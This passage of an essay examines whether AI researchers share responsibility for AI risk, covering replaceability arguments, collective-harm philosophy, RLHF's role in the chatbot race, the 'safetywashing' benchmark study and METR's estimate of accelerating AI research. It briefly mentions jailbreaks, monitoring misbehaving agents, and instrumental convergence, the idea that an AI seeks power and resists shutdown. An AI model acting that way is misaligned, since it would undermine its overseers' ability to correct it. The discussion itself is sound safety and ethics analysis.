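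The little evidence he found supports him. One study found that work on AI's present harms gained attention and resources in 2023, when extinction warnings were suddenly all over the news. In an experiment, people who had first read about AI safety were more willing to support action on present harms. Neither result is conclusive, since much else happened in 2023 and an experiment can't show where governments will spend their money. In 2026 the influence may have run the other way. Lichtenberg thinks Coxon's warning spread so far partly because Americans were already angry about data centres and electricity bills.

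Gebru and Torres make a deeper criticism in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). They argue that the quest for artificial general intelligence grew out of ideas with roots in eugenics and produces systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test properly, instead of one system meant to do everything. This history doesn't settle whether the danger is real, but their point about testing doesn't depend on the history. A researcher who accepts that point should turn down a job training general-purpose models, even if the risk of extinction is zero.

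## Whether one researcher's contribution matters

A researcher can believe that AI might cause a catastrophe and still deny adding to the danger. She can argue that if she turned down the job, the company would hire someone else, and the next model would come out at about the same time. This replacement argument is the personal version of the companies' claim that someone else will build AI anyway. It is often at least partly true, but it concerns her effect on the outcome, and people tend to use it to escape blame, which is a separate matter.

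### The arithmetic of being replaced

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that his country shouldn't do this research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover pointed out that the same excuse would cover almost any crime, since there is always somebody willing to work as a hired killer. Yet he thought it was very hard to refute, especially for people who judge actions by their consequences.

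In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2014) uses the same reasoning to compare careers. He imagines a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. If the next-best applicant would have saved nine, her taking the job saves only one more. The same subtraction applies to harm. An engineer who joins a petrochemical company so that she can give away much of her salary probably causes no more carbon emissions than the engineer who would otherwise have had the job. MacAskill argues that the people most at risk from climate change would ask her to take it if they understood this. This is a clever reply to the objection that the public never consented, but the consent it relies on is hypothetical.

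The subtraction leaves out what the unsuccessful applicant does instead. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, pointed out that there is really a chain of replacements. The applicant takes some other job, the person who would have had that job looks elsewhere, and so on. The full sum is therefore

net effect = your effect in the job − your replacement's effect in the job + the effects of all the other moves,

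and the other moves include your own, since you would have been doing something else.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that frontier companies employ 20,000 people, and that together these people raise the chance of human extinction by two percentage points. (Anthropic and OpenAI alone had about 16,000 staff in July 2026, going by the LinkedIn figures behind Andrew Trask's count of signatures.) Call one of them Ruth. She works on pretraining, and she took the job because she hopes AI will cure diseases. The average share of the risk is

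0.02 / 20,000 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that comes to 8,000 expected deaths. If Ruth's replacement would do 90% of what she does, her taking the job adds only the remaining 10%, or 800 deaths. That is much better than 8,000, but it is still more than twice as many people as died in the two 737 MAX crashes.

Each extra employee usually adds less risk than the one before, for instance because they all share the same chips, so an average share can be misleading. If the added risk grew with the square root of the number of staff, one more person would add half the average, and Ruth's 800 would become 400. Researchers also differ enormously, and someone who finds a much cheaper way to train large models might add a thousand times the average.

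What happens to the replacement can matter even more. Suppose he joins a rival company that couldn't otherwise have filled its vacancy, and does 90% as much work there as Ruth does in her job. Ruth's decision has then added a whole researcher to the industry, and the number of deaths attributed to it goes back up from 800 to 8,000. If he becomes a schoolteacher, the number stays at 800. So the replacement argument depends heavily on whether AI companies are short of good people.

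### How scarce are good researchers?

Very large pay offers suggest that some researchers are hard to replace, because a company is unlikely to pay a fortune for someone it could easily replace with someone nearly as good. In June 2025 Sam Altman said on a podcast that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told staff that only a few people in line for leadership jobs got offers near that size. Meta did hire several OpenAI researchers that summer, including Shengjia Zhao, who became chief scientist of its new AI laboratory. Investors presumably backed Yann LeCun's start-up in large part because he had founded it.

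These offers suggest that the replacement argument is weak for the most sought-after researchers. They are much weaker evidence about Ruth, who may have been one of many good applicants. They are also an imperfect measure of danger, because a company may pay extra to weaken a rival or to learn how the rival trains its models, and much of its gain is then the rival's loss. As AI takes over more research work, individual contributions may matter less for ordinary engineers and more for the few people who direct the AI.

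People who argue that someone else would have done their work should at least apply the argument to the good they do as well as the harm. A critic of MacAskill on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's ethics blog observed that people can feel wholly responsible for the good they do but less responsible for harm, because they share it with others. If Ruth's replacement would have caused 90% as much danger, he would presumably also have contributed 90% as much to curing diseases. A star researcher who accepts $100 million because nobody else can do the job can hardly claim that someone else would have done it.

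### When taking a dangerous job lowers the risk

The same calculation can favour taking the job. Suppose Ruth insists on safety tests that her replacement would skip, so her work adds 5,000 expected deaths instead of the 7,200 his would have added. Her work is still dangerous, but by taking the job she saves 2,200 lives on average.

Suppose a researcher moves to a safety team and lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. That would save 8,000 lives on average if the post would otherwise have stayed empty, but only 800 if someone else would have done 90% as well. Safety researchers are replaceable too, so the argument from replaceability reduces the good they can claim as well as the harm capabilities researchers have to answer for.

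MacAskill's real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have. Almost everyone admires him for it, so working for a terrible organisation can't always be wrong. But few AI researchers are in his position. Unlike Schindler, someone who works hard on the next model in the hope that her caution will influence her colleagues is making her organisation more effective.

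Glover was more doubtful about taking such jobs because of the side effects. A scientist who refuses weapons work on principle may make his colleagues think less of it. If he takes the job instead, the candidate who loses out to him will just complain about the shortage of jobs. If he takes it and then campaigns against weapons research, he will look like a hypocrite. If he takes it to work slowly, he has to deceive people every day, and may find it hard to keep the dishonesty out of the rest of his life. Glover also described "spirals", in which each person who acts makes others more likely to do the same. Geoffrey Irving hoped for a similar effect when he argued that if one company stopped, it would be easier for the others to stop.

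Glover admitted that side effects don't always favour refusal. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might influence nobody by turning the job down, while someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could influence many people. Jacob Coxon wasn't famous when he left Anthropic, but the huge audience for his warning probably mattered more than the vacancy he left on the pretraining team.

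### An experiment with mice

People behave worse when they think their own choice won't matter, at least in a laboratory. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) offered 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, €10 each to agree to the killing of healthy young mice. The participants first watched a video of mice dying in a gas chamber. Then 124 decided alone, each about one mouse, and the other 128 decided in groups of eight, with eight mice to a group. Nobody knew what the others were choosing. Anyone who chose the money got it, but if even one person in a group chose it, all eight mice died.

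Of the people who decided alone, 46.0% took the money. In the groups, 58.6% did, and every one of the groups' mice died. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals that a laboratory would normally have gassed, so the experiment actually saved some. Participants learned this only afterwards.)

The difference between 46.0% and 58.6% is only just statistically significant, but a second experiment found a larger difference. People chose between keeping €10 and giving €15 to a charity for children with cancer. Of those deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% in groups where one selfish choice cancelled everyone's donation. When the groups played again, 70.8% kept it. In another version, people chose in turn, and almost everyone who chose after somebody had cancelled the donation kept the money.

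Beliefs seem to explain much of this. Falk and Szech (2017), in an earlier version of the paper, reported that 17 people in the mouse experiment expected everyone else in their group to spare the mice, and only one of them took the money. At the other extreme, about 18% of those who were certain their choice made no difference refused the money anyway.

By acting on the excuse, participants also helped make it true. Falk and colleagues estimate that only about 9% of participants would have killed eight mice if the decision had been theirs alone. If group members had chosen to kill at that rate, each group would have had a 0.91<sup>8</sup>, or roughly 47%, chance of saving its mice, but no group saved them. The 9% comes from a statistical model rather than a test, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

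The students in the experiment were perfectly replaceable, because one student's choice killed the mice just as surely as another's. AI research takes skill, and one researcher is nearly always better or worse at it than the next. The students also made only one or two anonymous choices about a harm that benefited no one but themselves, while AI researchers spend years on work that many of them expect to save lives.

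Researchers also choose their employers, whereas the experimenters assigned the students to groups. In *Endogenous group formation and responsibility diffusion*, Brütt, Schram and Sonnemans (2020) let people choose whether to join a group. Some joined to spread the responsibility and others to make the group behave better, and frontier companies seem to have a similar mix of people. In the groups formed by the experimenters, responsibility became less diffuse with repetition, although Falk and colleagues had found the opposite. So there is no good estimate of how many AI researchers the excuse affects. Still, a researcher has reason to distrust the thought "someone else would do it" if it occurs to her just when she gets a good job offer.

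### Blame when thousands of people took part

Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer of Enron, went to prison for his part in hiding the company's losses. Falk and colleagues quote him as saying that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it". Most people would probably agree with him, but it is hard to explain why.

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the results. People often blame whoever is at the top, who may have known nothing about what happened, or the organisation as a whole, which excuses each member. Thompson wanted to judge individuals by what they contributed, what they knew and whether they could have acted differently.

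The attack on Hugging Face shows why it is hard to assign responsibility to individuals. Different people at OpenAI saw different warning signs, and perhaps nobody there knew enough to predict the break-in. On Thompson's approach, the people who saw the warning signs are more responsible than an engineer like Ruth would have been. But Ruth can't claim ignorance of the risk of extinction, because frontier companies' own staff keep warning about it. Even if someone else would have done her job, that doesn't change what she did or what she knew.

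Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* contains a purer case, the harmless torturers. A thousand people each turn a dial by one notch, which slightly increases the electric current through a victim. No single notch makes a difference the victim can feel, but together they cause agony. Each torturer can truthfully say that the victim would have been in just as much pain if he had left his dial alone. Parfit answered that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. This principle would count against Ruth's work however small its effect.

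In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky asks why my notch should belong to the set of acts that cause the pain if it makes no difference to the pain. In the AI industry, the set might include the work of the people who make the chips and of the company's cooks, and even the subscriptions that pay for the next model. A defender of Parfit's principle needs a reason to leave these out, because otherwise almost everyone is to blame.

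Glover's answer was to divide the harm among the people who cause it. He imagines a hundred armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, troubled by what they did, each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No bandit makes a noticeable difference to any one villager, but the villagers still lose their whole lunches. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. On that principle, Ruth's share would be the full 8,000 deaths. But he meant the principle for harms that come in degrees, and extinction either happens or it doesn't.

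Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, rejects crediting each person with an equal share of what a group achieves. If five people save 25 lives when four would have been enough, each one's share is five lives. By this measure, the fifth person could justify helping the others instead of saving someone else who will otherwise die, even though that help saves no additional lives. Kagan considers only the difference an act makes or might make.

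His example is a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most customers change nothing, but one in 25 causes the suffering of 25 more chickens. If a customer doesn't know which one she is, the expected effect of her purchase is one chicken's worth of suffering. Her purchase probably won't make any difference, but that doesn't excuse it.

Ruth might be in the same position. Suppose that a dangerous model will kill everyone if it arrives before the safety method that could control it. Suppose also that it could arrive anywhere from two years before the method to two years after, with every minute equally likely. If Ruth's work brings the model forward by a single minute, the chance that this makes it arrive before the method is about 1 in 2.1 million. That comes to about 3,800 expected deaths. These numbers are invented too, but they show that having only a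 tiny effect is a poor excuse when the possible harm is so large.

Nefsky's best-known objection to Kagan concerns the torturers. Kagan thinks there must be a notch at which the victim would start to say it hurts more, but Nefsky replied that he hadn't shown this. Pain might increase the way grains of sand become a heap, with no particular grain making the difference, and then the chance that one torturer matters could be zero rather than just small. In *Making a vague difference*, Gunnemyr (2024) says he thinks Nefsky found serious faults in Kagan's argument but didn't show that his conclusion was wrong. He argues that the best theories of vagueness support a threshold in all such cases.

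This dispute matters less for extinction than for torture, because whether everyone is dead is not vague. It would matter more if people lost control to AI gradually. In Ruth's case, a better objection to Kagan's reasoning is that the schedule may have slack. If the release has to wait for a delivery of chips, she could finish a week early without the model being released any sooner. This possibility reduces her expected effect, perhaps by a lot, but she would need to know quite a bit about the schedule to be sure that the effect was zero.

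In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people who intend to do their part in a joint project share in what the group does, so Ruth can share in it even if her own work makes no difference. Suppose two friends go for a picnic, and one spreads the blanket over a flower bed while the other is fetching the drinks. The second friend did nothing wrong, but it was their picnic, so he still owes the gardener some response, such as an apology. An OpenAI engineer who had nothing to do with the tests was in much the same position after the attack on Hugging Face. He might reasonably have felt that he should help to put things right, without feeling guilty.

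Kutz's account fits people working at one company better than it fits companies racing each other. Ruth and her colleagues are trying to build the same model, but she shares no project with engineers at rival companies, even if her results make them hurry. Someone who deliberately slowed the work down, as Schindler did, wouldn't be doing his part in it either. The friend with the drinks is accountable without being at fault, so, as Nefsky points out, Kutz still has to explain why it would be *wrong* to take part in a harmful project when taking part changes nothing. One answer is that the friend couldn't have expected any damage and the torturers could. Ruth is in between, since she doesn't expect a catastrophe but knows one is possible.

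If Ruth's replacement would do 90% of her work, she has something to answer for under each of these theories. The theories disagree if he would do exactly as much as she does and her taking the job changes nothing else. In that case, Kagan has no reason to object to her taking it, Parfit could still call it wrong, and Kutz would still hold her accountable for the company's model. If the replacement would do more harm, Kagan would want her to take the job, and Kutz would still hold her accountable. Those two verdicts are compatible, because Ruth could be right to take the job and still owe something to the people her company harms.

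### What good motives change

Good motives don't alter the arithmetic. If Ruth cared only about money but did the same work, she would still add 800 expected deaths.

Ruth's good intentions can affect how much blame she deserves. Many philosophers think it is worse to intend a harm than to foresee it as a side effect. A pilot who bombs a munitions factory, knowing that some civilians nearby will die, does something less bad than a pilot who aims at the civilians. Ruth doesn't want anyone to die, so nobody can fairly accuse her of intending harm. But MacAskill, who uses the bombing example, says it wouldn't seem right to cause 100 civilian deaths to save 101 other civilians. By that standard, Ruth needs to expect her work to do much more good than harm.

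Ruth's worry about the risk can make her more blameworthy. A colleague might do the same work, also hoping to cure diseases, but not believe that AI could cause human extinction. If he has looked into the question honestly, he can plead that he didn't know, but Ruth can't. Her concern may be admirable, but it also gives her a stronger duty to find out what her work does and to act on what she learns.

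Glover warned against confusing judging actions with judging people. He was criticising those who refuse, whatever the consequences, to take part in something bad, and thought we could admire their character while believing they had made the wrong decision. The same is true of people who do take part. Ruth's kindness, courage and sincerity are very little evidence about whether she should have taken the job.

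Good motives don't excuse a researcher, but they can reduce the blame if they lead her to check her effect on the risk and to change course if she finds she is adding to it. Matuschak (2023) publicly examined his own effect in *What is my personal moral responsibility with respect to AI risk?* He was excited about language models and had ideas for tools that would use them. He asked whether designing such tools, or even talking about them, would make the danger so much worse that he ought to stop. He hadn't reached an answer when he wrote the notes, but he deserves some credit for asking, because he knew that a yes might more or less end his career. If nothing would persuade Ruth to leave her job, her good intentions shouldn't count for much.

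## Whether safety research also speeds up AI

Ruth works on pretraining, so her work clearly makes AI more capable. A colleague on the safety team may also be making it more capable, or easier to sell, without meaning to. If the colleague works out how part of a model functions, for example, an engineer can use that knowledge to design a better model. The most debated case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that helped make ChatGPT a success.

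### From backflips to ChatGPT

In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Researchers usually had to write a formula for the reward, and a poor one produces failures like the boat-racing AI that never finished the course. Nobody can write a good formula for a graceful backflip or a helpful answer, though people recognise both when they see them.

Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, worked on this problem with colleagues there and at DeepMind, including Dario Amodei and Jan Leike. Their method, published in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), replaces the formula with a person's choices. The person watches two short clips of the system's attempts and picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. The system then learns to get high scores from this model while the person keeps comparing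 clips.

If the reward model gives clip A a total score of *R*<sub>A</sub> and clip B a total of *R*<sub>B</sub>, it predicts that the person will choose A with probability

*e*<sup>*R*<sub>A</sub></sup> / (*e*<sup>*R*<sub>A</sub></sup> + *e*<sup>*R*<sub>B</sub></sup>).

Equal scores give a 50% chance that the person picks clip A, and a lead of 2 for clip A gives 88%. When the person's choices differ from the predictions, training adjusts the scores. The formula allows for random mistakes, but *B-Pref* (2021), a set of tests for such methods, cautions that the formula can lead to wrong inferences about the preferences of people who are irrational in other ways.

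The method needed little human time. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. Even 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, or $36 at the American minimum wage.

OpenAI later applied the method to its language model GPT-3. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word in text from the internet, so it might respond to a question with more questions. Long Ouyang and colleagues described the training in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). First, contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. Next, contractors ranked several answers to the same request, and a reward model learned from the rankings. Finally, OpenAI trained the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly. OpenAI called the result InstructGPT.

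People preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time when the two models were the same size, and still did 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few examples of good answers to work from. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the full GPT-3, which had 175 billion. In tasks such as summarising a text, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3. For the largest model, the final stage of training took less than 2% of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

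A safety method had made a model more appealing than a rival over a hundred times its size, for very little money. The method didn't teach the model much, but mainly made its existing abilities easier for people to use. InstructGPT was at first slightly worse than GPT-3 at some standard tests of reading and translation, until OpenAI mixed some of the original training text back in. Making a model easier to use is still worth a lot to a company selling it.

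OpenAI trained a newer model in much the same way, using example conversations in which people played both the user and the AI, and released it as ChatGPT in November 2022. It had a million users within five days, and Google and Microsoft were soon racing to release their own chatbots.

### Did human feedback start the race?

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (January 2023), Christiano stood by the work he had done on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was for people to judge its actions and train it on their judgements. He expected this to fail in some cases once AI did things that people couldn't evaluate, and he wanted researchers to work on remedies, such as having AI help the judges. But they couldn't test these until the basic method worked. He didn't think all progress on RLHF was progress on alignment.

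Christiano also denied that RLHF had sped up AI much. He wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now" because companies could get nearly as much from imitation, the first step of InstructGPT's training. He added that if researchers had avoided it, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then had a more sudden shock.

One critic, commenting on Christiano's post, was "very confused" by its claim about the bottom line so soon after ChatGPT's release. The critic thought RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The critic also believed that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities research as much as an investment of about $10 billion would have, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation, and that most of this effect was due to RLHF.

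The InstructGPT results partly support both sides. Models trained only by imitation did much better than GPT-3, as Christiano's argument requires, but human feedback improved them further. The $10 billion figure is one person's guess, and the critic gave RLHF too much of the credit, since ChatGPT was also built on a newer model, was free and had a simple chat window.

Another commenter on the same post made the replacement argument that someone else would probably have developed RLHF. John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, was already an expert in reinforcement learning and, the commenter wrote, would "pretty obviously do this or something else equally good". If Schulman would soon have invented RLHF for commercial reasons, Christiano's team did little to speed up AI, but it also gave safety researchers only a head start. The commenter thought the best objection to the work was that most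 of the research meant to build on RLHF hadn't worked well on GPT-3. This suggests that safety researchers couldn't do much with the head start.

RLHF probably brought the chatbot boom forward by some months. Many years seems less likely, because a capable team was already moving in the same direction. The argument is now mostly of historical interest, because much of AI's recent progress comes from reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and people don't have to compare them. But the history of RLHF still shows how little control the inventors of a safety method have over its use. Christiano wanted a foundation for harder alignment research, while companies adopted RLHF because it made a better product.

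### Safety tests that mostly measure ability

Companies often report that a new model does better on safety tests than the old one. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues investigated whether such models are safer or just more capable.

Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They combined each model's scores into one number using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation between models. They then ranked the models by general ability and by their results on each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed (Spearman's correlation). A correlation of 100% means the rankings were identical, 0% that they were unrelated,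 and −100% that one was the reverse of the other. For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
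| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Calibration error | Is as confident as it should be | 20.1% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's view | −66.8% |
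| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half the safety tests largely measured ability, so a company could improve its results simply by training a larger model. More capable models knew more about right and wrong, as the ETHICS results show. They did worse on some other tests because they were more likely to flatter users and knew more that would help someone build a weapon.

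Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when people present a gain in ability as a gain in safety. It needn't be deliberate, since a paper may count as safety research because a well-known safety researcher wrote it. Companies also want to look responsible, and applicants for safety grants have a reason to describe ordinary research as safety research.

These correlations don't show that any particular safety project made AI more capable. A researcher can try a method on one model and check whether the model's safety score rises while its general ability stays the same. Ren and colleagues reply that once a test becomes popular, people stop making such careful comparisons and use a bigger model to get a better score. They also warn that a low correlation doesn't make a test good, since a test that measured nothing useful could have one too.

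The strongest of these models were far weaker than today's, so the exact figures may no longer hold. A later test called MASK, which Ren and others published in 2025, supports the general point. It separates honesty from accuracy by checking whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. But several researchers worked on both studies, so MASK isn't an independent check.

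### Interpretability and evaluations

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a model, partly so that people can detect deception. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns. If a text has mentioned Marie Curie once, they help the model predict "Curie" after the next "Marie". Later that year a group at Stanford used a small task based on this finding in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, a paper about a less compute-intensive alternative to the transformer, the standard design for language models. Existing versions of the alternative did badly on the task. The group designed one that did well, and it was almost as good as a transformer at predicting ordinary text.

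This is a clear case of safety research helping capabilities research, but probably not an important one. The Stanford group was already trying to improve the alternative and might have found the same weakness with another test. Interpretability research could do more harm if it ever explained in detail why some models learn faster than others.

Evaluations, which measure what a model can do, spread differently. GPQA, one of the tests in the table, is a set of difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It was designed to help experts practise getting reliable answers from AI that knows more than they do. Companies now use GPQA to show how good their models are at science, and a hard test like this gives engineers a target.

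An evaluation can also uncover information that would be useful to rival developers. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it had removed evidence from this report on its pace of research because the information "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic may well be right, but the removal leaves the public less able to check METR's conclusions.

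### When AI does the research

Many safety researchers hope that AI will do much of their work. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, to build an automated alignment researcher. METR has already used AI to help read transcripts from the Hugging Face attack. But safety and capabilities research require many of the same skills, such as reading papers, writing code and running experiments. A system that can do one can do much of the other, and the company that owns it decides which kind of research it does.

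METR's assessment is the best public evidence of how such systems are affecting AI capabilities. METR spent eleven weeks on it, interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees and examining data on the company's computing power, staffing and unreleased models. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its AI. These details come from *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a report on Bot Mutiny, a little-known AI news site.

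METR's main measure was an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) treats the data from unreleased models as quite important, because the scores of the public models alone could reflect a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

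The result depends on how METR analysed the data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable methods gave from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and that including other companies' models lowered the result to 1.4 times. The benchmarks also consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, so the figure might not apply to messier work. METR attributes 80% of the speed-up to AI, a judgement that outsiders can't fully check.

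If the estimate is roughly right, AI must be making the researchers themselves much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't work on the assessment or see the removed evidence.) Suppose that half of all progress used to come from larger training runs and half from better methods. If training runs keep growing at the old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total, since 1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1. Improving methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, the rate of improvement grows with the square root of labour, so tripling that rate takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's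 staff say informally that AI makes them about twelve times as productive, but people are often poor judges of their own productivity.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks METR gave AI too much of the credit. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't explain the speed-up. But a company whose researchers have more ideas also has a good reason to buy more computing power for experiments. Karthik Tadepalli uses a model in which

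progress ∝ labour<sup>0.55</sup> × experimental computing power<sup>0.45</sup>.

If AI triples the labour and nothing else changes, progress becomes about 1.8 times as fast. If the company triples its experimental computing power too, progress becomes three times as fast. By his calculation, AI's direct share of the speed-up is less than half. The dispute about causes matters for policy because a limit on experimental computing power would slow research more if he is right.

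None of this shows how much faster safety research is going. It would have helped if METR had checked how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, as Anthropic had planned, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. There is some reason to expect safety research to gain less, because AI improves fastest at tasks with clear answers, and it is easier to score a model's programming than to tell whether it would betray its users if it got the chance. The parts of safety research that do have clear scores, such as finding jailbreaks, should speed up as well.

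Speeding up safety research and AI development equally would still do some harm. If safety research needed ten more years and dangerous AI were eight years away, doubling the speed of both would leave safety one year late instead of two. But lawmakers would have four years to act instead of eight, and treaties and elections would take as long as before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) suggests that companies can also be slow to notice that AI is speeding up research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

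### Choosing work that helps safety more

Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002 that people should try to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones, even if they can't stop the dangerous ones altogether. Safety researchers can use this idea, called differential development, to choose projects. A project can improve AI's capabilities as long as it helps safety more.

Suppose a project brings forward the date when people know how to control powerful AI by *a* months, and the date when someone builds it by *b* months. It makes safety more likely to come first if

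*a* > *b*.

A project does harm if it gains six months for safety but brings powerful AI seven months closer. One that gains only a month still does good if it doesn't speed up AI at all. Both numbers should include only progress that wouldn't have happened without the project. Nobody can measure them precisely, and Christiano and his critics would give very different values for RLHF. But researchers can often tell which of two projects would speed up AI less.

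Ren and colleagues suggest some practical checks. A researcher can ask whether the problem is likely to disappear as models get larger. If so, AI companies will probably solve it anyway, and she should work on one that will persist or get worse, such as flattery or knowledge of weapons. When she tests her method, she can measure general ability as well as safety and publish both results. It is a good sign if the method makes a model much harder to jailbreak but no better at programming. If it raises both scores, she can ask whether a company with no interest in safety would have paid for it.

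These checks can miss commercial effects. A bank might buy a model only because it is hard to jailbreak, even if the protection adds nothing to the model's abilities. Similarly, a company that can catch misbehaving agents by monitoring them may be more willing to give its agents freedom. The checks could also count against research that is worth doing even though it makes AI more capable. Christiano thought that researchers had to build a useful method before they could study how it fails, and they may need a very capable AI to practise supervising one that knows more than they do. A researcher who makes that argument should be able to say which safety problem the extra ability will help her solve, and be prepared to stop if it doesn't help.

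Companies can apply the same idea to computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they divide their computing power, how much of their research is done by AI, and how well people oversee it. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, go further and suggest moving computing power away from capabilities research. In their illustration, capabilities research takes 66% of a company's computing power without pacing and 20% with it. Auditors would check the company's records of what each job on its chips was for, and Dean and Larsen think extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6%, even if the company tried to cheat. The auditors would still need a rule for work that serves both safety and capabilities, such as training models with human feedback, which they would probably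 have counted as safety research in 2017.

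## How company pressures act on good intentions

A safety researcher may know which of her projects would speed up AI least and still spend the year on another, because her company sets the deadlines and pays her partly in shares. Pressures like these might help explain why people keep building something they think could kill everyone.

Perhaps most researchers at AI companies don't really believe in the danger. Or they believe in it but judge their own part too kindly, because the job is a good one. Or they see the danger but feel trapped, since a rival would take the lead if they stopped. Outsiders have trouble telling these explanations apart, because a researcher whose judgement is biased will also say, sincerely, that rivals leave her no choice.

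### What researchers believe

The largest survey of AI researchers is three years old. In October 2023, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at a leading AI conference or in a leading journal. About 15% of the people they contacted took part.

A survey asked 1,321 AI researchers how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently and severely disempowered. The median answer was 5%, but a minority with much higher estimates pulled the mean up to 16.2%. These estimates depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% on nearly the same question among people who came to a Harvard event on the subject.

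A 5% chance of extinction is a serious risk, but most of the researchers didn't conclude that AI should slow down. When asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 39% a faster one. In addition, 55% thought that people's worries about AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research. A researcher who holds these views can keep working on AI without deceiving herself.

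However, only about a tenth of participants said they had thought extensively about the social impact of smarter-than-human AI. Those who had thought more about AI's risks gave higher chances of an extremely bad outcome. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found a similar pattern, with the people least familiar with AI safety also the least concerned. Only 21% of the 111 experts it surveyed had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal has reason to seek power and resist being switched off. Learning about the danger may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to learn about it.

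The answers also weren't very consistent. When Grace and colleagues asked a different group about extinction caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, 51% put the chance at 10% or more, compared with 47% for the broader question, even though the narrower event can't be more likely. The difference is small enough to be chance, but people were still guessing. The low response rate is less worrying than it looks, because Grace and colleagues paid participants, revealed little about the subject in the invitation, and found no strong signs that worried people were more willing to respond.

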